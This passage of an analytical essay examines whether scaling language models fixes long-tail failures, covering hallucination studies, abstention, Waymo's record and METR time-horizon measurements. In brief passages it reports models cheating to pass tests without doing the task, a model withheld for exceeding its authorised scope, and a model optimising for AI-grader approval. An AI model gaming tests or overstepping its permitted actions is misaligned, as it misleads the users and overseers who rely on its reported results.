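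Both sides can cite this result, because the uncovered share always shrinks with scale but never reaches zero. No particular skill stays out of reach if developers keep scaling, but there are always more cases like the ones Marcus worries about. An improvement from 5% to 2.2% would not help someone who can only stop checking the model's work when failures fall below 0.8%.

The number of extra skills needed to shorten the tail depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured well. For Pythia, a family of small open models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. If α were that low, halving the uncovered share would take about 4,200 times as many skills. But this exponent describes the total loss, and a fit that allowed for a floor below which loss cannot fall would give a higher one. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions into groups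 that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. From the sizes of the groups, they estimated an α of about 0.24, which would make the factor 18. They put the uncertainty in α at 0.2 or more, so the factor could be anywhere from about five to tens of millions.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model can accurately predict the effect of network size but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that models learn everything in discrete pieces. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of all at once.

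The argument about rare cases, though, depends mainly on the assumption that skills are independent, so that learning one never makes another easier. A rare case can be easy if it needs only a common skill. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of those sums may not be in a model's training data, but one skill is enough to add any pair. A stranger's birthday has to be learned separately, because nothing else the model has learned will help. A larger model could handle a great many unexpected situations that weren't in its training data if they are mostly like sums, but it would have to learn them one by one if they are mostly like birthdays.

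### How well models remember rare facts

Arbitrary facts fit the assumption of independence best, and researchers have measured them most thoroughly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000.

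To test whether the documents were the cause, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. The second version was considerably less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On rare facts, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that a BLOOM model would have needed more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. That is about 100,000 times as many as a $100 billion model would have. People were a hard standard to match because they had the relevant text in front of them.

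A newer estimate is much less discouraging. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, according to whether the references existed, had the right details and were relevant. For 16 of the models, this formula explained about 60% of the variation in scores:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

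Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Under this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. A $100 billion model with around 10 trillion parameters would score roughly 0.8 on it by the formula, and probably less in practice, because mixture-of-experts models did worse than the formula predicts. It would handle obscure topics much better than today's models do, but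 still clearly worse than they handle climate change.

Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but his co-authors validated it without him. The service agreed with 94% of the human reviewers' ratings and never accepted a reference that they had judged to be fake. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers, as the quantization model predicts. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

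Better training methods may not help much with rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on questions of increasing obscurity, down to the research fields of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size across 93 open models. Within the test's precision, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that developers can find more compact ways to carry out a procedure, but a fact such as a founding date takes up the same space however good the training is. This is a preprint by a single author at a company, but if it's right, developers can only get a model to know more rare facts by making it larger.

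But some apparent gaps in knowledge are failures of recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. The strongest models, including GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without a chain of thought, however, they could not recall 25–33% of the facts when the questions were worded differently or asked in reverse. For example, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there.

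Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The preceding text may have helped the models guess, so the estimated share of stored facts could be too high. Facts in Wikipedia are also less obscure than many of Li's. Still, existing models already store some rare facts, and developers can improve recall of them without making the models larger.

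### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model that doesn't know a fact tends to make one up, or hallucinate, instead of saying it doesn't know. In ordinary text, a date usually follows "Her birthday is". If the model hasn't learned the date, it gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over every day of the year. It will then produce a date, which will almost always be wrong.

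They also estimate how often this happens, using an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More exactly, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

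Here *s* is the share of training examples that are facts seen once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, is the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a billion examples, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so the minimum is about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model.

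Unlike the impossibility proofs by Mohsin and colleagues, this result gives a minimum rate, which is the same for models of any size. More text can lower it, but slowly. If facts follow a long tail with α at 0.3, halving the share that appears only once takes about 20 times as much text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the result, from 2024, gives no minimum once the training text is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it. The newer version doesn't have this problem, but it still covers only arbitrary facts.

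The result also covers only calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Pretraining keeps a model calibrated, which leads it to guess, but post-training can change that.

### Hallucination and model size

Measurements from 2026 suggest that size helps much more with some kinds of hallucination than with others. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models programming requests that nobody could satisfy. Some were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others sounded routine but named a software package or feature that doesn't exist. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and failed if it wrote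 the code anyway:

| Type of request | Models of up to 7 billion parameters | Models of at least 80 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible in theory | 84% failed | 32% failed |
| Nonexistent package or feature | 88% failed | 61% failed |

The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, invented instructions for all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. This is a security risk because an attacker can register a package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it.

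The two rows differ in the same way as sums and birthdays. A model can work out that a request contradicts itself or a known theorem, even if it has never seen that request, but it can't work out whether someone has published a package called dotenv-vault-lite. A larger model has memorised more package names, but it would have to know practically all of them to be sure that a particular one doesn't exist. The models also differed in ways other than size, so training methods probably account for some of the improvement. In one family, the 20 and 120 billion parameter models had the same overall failure rate.

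Newer models haven't clearly improved on this problem either. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models name nonexistent packages when they write code for ordinary requests. For five newer models, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in a similar 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%. Several of the five are small or medium-sized, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate, so the comparison doesn't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

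Size has a similarly uneven effect on general knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to show that they knew the subject of the question 55% of the time, compared with 12% for larger commercial models. The details improved less, and about 40% of the responses from the better models contained one false fact. Such an answer may be harder to catch than one that is wrong throughout.

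### Abstaining and looking things up

Developers can reduce hallucination without a larger model by training the model to answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low. Most tests discourage this because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% confident would then lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

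Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, compared models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. Their published rates imply the following results for models available in November 2025:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
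| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong ones. Many people would prefer it for work where a false answer is worse than none. These models are now several generations old, but the results show that how much a model gets right and how well it avoids wrong answers can vary separately. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during RL significantly reduced wrong answers. The models lost little usefulness, especially the larger ones, so scaling models up and training them to abstain may work well together.

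Abstaining prevents a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one, which a harness can find by looking the fact up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the relevant Wikipedia passage, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. Even a simple keyword search that supplied three paragraphs made models more accurate on both common and rare facts. To catch a nonexistent software package, the harness only has to check the name against the official registry, which is more reliable than any model's memory.

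A model that looks things up can still fail, because the search can miss the right document or the model can misread it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that were not in the documents they were given. GLM-4.5 invented nothing when it had about 32,000 tokens of documents, but most models invented more as the documents got longer. One small model, Granite-4-Tiny, made up an answer 96% of the time with 128,000 tokens.

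These methods work best when someone has written the answer down, which is usually true of facts. They are less useful in a situation nobody has described, where a model may not notice anything unusual. Dasu and colleagues found that models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but invented code for a fictional package 94% of the time when its name was spelled correctly. The models responded to how suspicious a request looked, but the most dangerous rare cases may look ordinary.

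### What happened to driverless cars

When Marcus criticised the $100 billion investment in driverless cars in March 2024, he made a partial exception for Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel, but only in "a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly very good weather". He doubted that they could cope with bad weather, poorly mapped roads or different driving habits, and noted that by many accounts Waymo still lost money on each ride.

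An accident in Phoenix in December 2023 illustrates what he meant by an outlier. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into another lane. A Waymo car misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. A human driver might never have seen a vehicle towed like that either, but would probably have understood that it would follow the tow truck. After the collisions, Waymo corrected the software in its whole fleet.

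By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and had begun to offer trips on freeways. That is a much better record than the word "crippled" suggests. But none of these cities has snowy winters, and Waymo was still preparing to open in places that do, such as Denver and Detroit. It had shown that its service could grow, but not yet that it could handle bad weather.

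Waymo's safety record is strong where it drives. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. They could not reliably compare deaths, because American drivers have a fatal crash only about once in 80 million miles.

Unusual situations continued to cause trouble. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in much of the city. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the workers couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Asking for help works well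 for rare cases that happen one at a time, but a single unusual event can produce thousands at once.

Some of Waymo's progress probably came from scale. Waymo reported in 2025 that its models' predictions of how other road users would move improved as a power law with training compute, much like the loss of an LLM. But much of the system is engineering. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. They use detailed maps that Waymo makes before it opens in a city, and they can pull over or ask a remote worker a question. Nobody has published how much each of these contributed, so Waymo's success is evidence that a company can manage a long tail of rare cases, but not that a larger model alone would have done it.

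### Where the comparison holds

Driving and language both have a long tail of rare cases, and a system can do well on ordinary cases for years before anyone knows how it handles the rare ones. Marcus was also right that an impressive demonstration can come long before a dependable product. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and the public couldn't ride without a safety driver until more than a decade later.

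The comparison has limited relevance to a $100 billion model, though, because the disappointing years of driverless cars didn't test what happens at very large scale. Most of the $100 billion spent on the cars was spread across many companies, and it paid for vehicles, sensors and test drivers as well as software. A car's computer also has limited space and must react within a fraction of a second, which restricts the size of the model it can run. A data center has more space, and most questions don't need an answer that quickly.

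An LLM's mistakes are also often easier to catch before they do harm. A car at speed has to do something at every moment, and even stopping can be dangerous. An LLM that is asked about an obscure contract can usually decline to answer, look it up or take another hour, and a person can read the result before acting on it. Many uses of LLMs can therefore tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable on a road. This advantage disappears when developers let a model take actions that can't wait or be undone, such as making payments or operating machinery.

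In one respect, rare cases are a harder problem for LLMs than for driverless cars. Waymo reduced the number of rare cases its cars met by choosing which streets to drive on, and it could wait to add a city until it was ready. A general-purpose chatbot accepts questions about anything from anyone, so its developer cannot survey the cases in advance. A business can limit the cases itself, for example by using a model only to sort insurance claims of a few familiar types and sending the rest to its staff. That system would be more like Waymo in Phoenix. Much of its reliability would come from the limit and the staff, and it might not need a $100 billion model.

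## Reliability on long tasks

Even a model that handles only familiar insurance claims will sometimes get one wrong that it would get right on another attempt. This inconsistency matters more on longer tasks, because they have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose an agent, meaning a model in a harness that lets it act step by step, gets 99% of its steps right. If one wrong step ruins the job, it will complete only about 37% of hundred-step jobs.

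### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures what agents can do by the length of the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the agent takes. METR usually pays several people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

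METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The constant *a* reflects the agent's ability, and *b* is how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5, and its 80% horizon is the value at which *p* is 0.8.

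GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was at least 16 hours. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task, because the work could be split among a thousand people.

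### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. He supposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. If the rate of failure is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* without failing is

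*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−λ*t*)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Setting *S*(*t*) equal to a required success rate *p* gives a horizon of −ln *p* / λ. The rate λ cancels out when we compare two horizons:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For *p* = 0.8 the factor is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

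The model explains why an agent with a one-day horizon doesn't also have a two-day horizon, even though two days' work can be a day's work done twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Mythos Preview would have about a 4% chance of failing in each hour of human work. The middle column below shows what this implies. The last column instead uses METR's type of curve, drawn through 50% success at 16 hours and 80% at 4 hours. Naam gives the 4-hour figure in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, taking it from METR's chart.

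| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 58 seconds |

A model that can often do two days' work would fail less than 0.8% of the time only on tasks of up to about 11 minutes, assuming its failure rate stays constant throughout a task. Someone who needs that level of reliability before they stop checking the model's work would still have to check it on longer tasks.

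No one has measured the values in the last two rows. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since an agent that is 99% reliable should fail only one attempt in a hundred. The choice of curve can also change the estimate a lot. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be about two minutes at a constant failure rate, but only about half a minute on METR's type of curve.

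The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found doubling times of 207 and 204 days, respectively. So models have become more reliable on any given task, while the ratio between the horizons has stayed about the same. On a task that takes a person an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time in early 2025, whereas Mythos Preview would succeed about 95% of the time according to either column of the table. But users who assign longer tasks as models improve will still see about as many failures as before.

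If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That lag is nearly four years with the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, and about two years with the four-month doubling time of more recent estimates. Both figures assume that the trend continues.

### Why the measured 80% horizons are shorter

The measured 80% horizons have been consistently shorter than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's results for GPT-5:

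| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 5.2 hours or more | About 4 hours |

Any one of these gaps could be noise, and Ord considered the first to be within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. Agents either fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, or fail less often on long ones.

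One possible reason is that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. An agent might misunderstand the instructions at the start but rarely go wrong once it has found a sound approach. In February 2026, Ord came to think that failure rates do decline this way.

Another possible reason, which Ord noted in 2025, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and nine hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but its overall 50% horizon is about 2.5 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a quarter as long. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones account for most of the successes at long lengths.

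METR's repeated runs show that GPT-5's chance of success varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, six runs would all succeed on fewer than 2% of the tasks and all fail on fewer than 2%.

This changes what a 50% success rate means for a user. If every failure were bad luck, a user with a program to check results could let the agent try six times and get a correct one in 98% of cases. Assuming METR ran GPT-5 six times per task, as it does now, six attempts solved only about two thirds of these tasks. That version of the agent could not do the remaining third, however often it tried. A single success rate does not distinguish tasks the agent fails only some of the time, where retrying helps,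 from tasks it cannot do.

The success curve alone can't show whether failure rates fall during a task or tasks merely differ in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curve can result from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during each task, depending on how the tasks differ. It uses repeated runs to tell these possibilities apart.

If the failure rate is constant during a task, two separate attempts at a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a two-hour task, because each involves two hours at the same risk. If the rate falls during a task, the single two-hour attempt is more likely to succeed, because its second hour is safer than its first. If the rate rises, the two one-hour attempts are more likely to both succeed.

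In the older of METR's two public data sets, all five leading models did better on the two short attempts, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the newer one, this was clear for only three of the five leading models for which Zhao could compare attempts made in separate batches. When he kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people directly, it was not clear for any leading model. He found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. Another analysis he cites also suggests a rising failure rate. It found that an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts when tasks are about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate were constant, they would have to be four times shorter.

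Zhao's result depends on assumptions that METR's data can't test. For example, long tasks must contain the same mix of easy and hard work as short ones, and a two-hour task must be like a one-hour task that goes on longer. If a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs, the results could look the same without any rise in the failure rate during the task. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI tools did much of the mathematics, though Zhao says he checked it himself. Even so, the result seriously weakens the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

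People's success rates seem to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In the data Ord used, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. But the group also included people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern for the same reason that mixed tasks do.

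### The longest measured horizons

METR warns that its time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR therefore has few tasks that the best models reliably fail, so it can't tell where their success rate drops to half. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is within the range that the tasks cover, but the 50% horizon is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours, the 80% horizon would be only an eighth as long.

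The uncertainty was already large for earlier models. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first is the most relevant to reliability, because someone who asked for working software would not count code that only tricks the tests as a success.

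On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from new tests that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. If that means models succeed half the time on 40-hour tasks, a constant failure rate would imply 80% success on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% success on tasks of about 35 minutes.

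Equal ratios between horizons may not mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI systems depends on the time people need, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

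The same flat stretch makes high-reliability horizons hard to estimate. If a 3-minute task is about as hard as a 25-minute one, requiring a slightly higher success rate can move the horizon from 25 minutes to 3. The estimates of 10 and 14 minutes for Mythos Preview at 99% fall in this range, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Errors at each step

Researchers have to observe the same kind of task at several lengths to find out what happens during a long one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needed no planning and no knowledge from training. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers to a running total.

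Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing 34 steps without a mistake. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. On a test of single steps, the last improvement would be less than one percentage point, and people might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models could keep a running total correct for many more turns than smaller models, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn.

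The errors were not independent, however. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the earlier conversation contained mistakes. The researchers showed this by editing the record of previous turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. A next-token predictor continues the text it has, and text full of errors is more likely to continue with another error.

Making the models larger improved their accuracy at each step but did not remove this effect. Models that wrote out a chain of thought before each answer largely avoided it, and they could also do many more steps in a single turn. The experiment's task was artificial, and a real project gives an agent chances to notice a mistake, such as when a program crashes, but agents don't always use them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents based on a small model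 rarely recovered from early wrong turns unless they looked ahead.

On the long-tail estimate, a $100 billion site would cut GPT-4's gaps in coverage to about 44% of their size. If errors per step fell by the same factor, then by the arithmetic of steps the model could do tasks roughly 2.3 times longer at any required success rate. But METR's 50% horizon grew about 240-fold from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. Either errors per step fall much faster with scale than gaps in rare knowledge do, or most of that growth came from something other than scale.

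### Consistency and model size

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) tested whether larger models are more consistent by comparing successive models of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, were more accurate overall. But they still failed on some easy questions while answering hard ones, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely trust them. They also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had declined to answer. These models predate chain-of-thought training with RL, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

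Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied recent agents. They argue that a single success rate hides most of what engineers mean by reliability, and they measure four things separately:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with small changes, such as a rewording of the instructions;
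- predictability, or whether its confidence indicates when it will fail;
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

They found that agents' reliability had improved much less than their accuracy. This is consistent with GPT-5's results on METR's tasks, a third of which it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. An agent's average success rate can rise because it can do new tasks, even if it is no more reliable on the tasks it could already do some of the time.

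*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), from researchers working with Anthropic, divides model error into bias and variance. Bias is systematic error, such as giving the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated, while variance is inconsistent error, such as giving several different wrong answers. The researchers define "incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance. They found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on hard tasks.

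A higher share of incoherent errors doesn't make a model less reliable overall. Suppose a small model fails 20% of the time, always in the same way, and a large one fails 5% of the time at random. The large model's errors are entirely incoherent by this measure, but most people would prefer it. Running the large model several times and taking the most common answer would also remove many of its errors. But users can learn where the small model fails and avoid those cases, which they can't do with random errors.

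A consistent agent also has to avoid actions outside its authorised scope. According to Reuters, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within that scope in internal tests.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR measures time horizons on unusually tidy tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The tasks involve no other people or agents. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

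In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported the share of real research tasks inside the company that its agents completed on their own, grouped by how long OpenAI estimated a person would need. The last two rows below are rough calculations from those rates, made by assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the results.

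| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview, although OpenAI's agents in October were probably more capable than that model. The success rate also fell slowly as tasks got longer. The agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones, whereas a constant failure rate would have reduced the second figure to about 21%. As with METR's tasks, this suggests that agents do well on some long jobs and badly on some short ones.

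Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A researcher would learn more from knowing which of these jobs an agent was doing than from an average time horizon.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues from OpenAI's data that benchmark charts are badly misleading. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes, a figure he adjusted upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give about 9 minutes. He calculates that estimates extrapolating METR's time horizons from general capability scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He finds the horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress,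 more than 100 times too long.

Some of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be. Naam acknowledges that a company's own expert might finish the same work up to ten times faster, so a one-hour task for METR could be a six-minute task at OpenAI. Naam is right that a tenfold difference can't explain a 33-fold gap, but that gap also includes any error in the extrapolation. METR's last measured 80% horizon, 4 hours for Mythos Preview, is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Most of that smaller gap could come from familiarity with the work, though newer models should have made the gap wider.

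Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmarks. The rough calculation above shows a similar pattern from March, when the 50% horizon began a 2.6-fold rise while the 80% horizon hardly grew. If that's right, agents are learning to do harder work without becoming much more dependable on easy work, which is close to what Marcus expected.

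This is unreliable, however, because small errors can change the 80% horizon a lot. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied horizon would be 28 minutes, more than double the March figure. Naam's estimate has a better basis than two points because he had OpenAI's results for more task lengths and months. But researchers also choose their agents' tasks, and they may assign harder and vaguer ones as agents improve. The measured success rate would then understate the improvement.

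Other tests from November 2026, which did not use time horizons, also showed that real work is harder for models than benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. METR's update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The article suggests that this is because RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

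Users of GPT-6.2 Astra have noticed the same unevenness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. Such an agent could have a very long time horizon on METR's tasks, where the instructions are complete and a program scores the result, and still need supervision on a half-hour office task.

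## Reasoning and planning in unfamiliar situations

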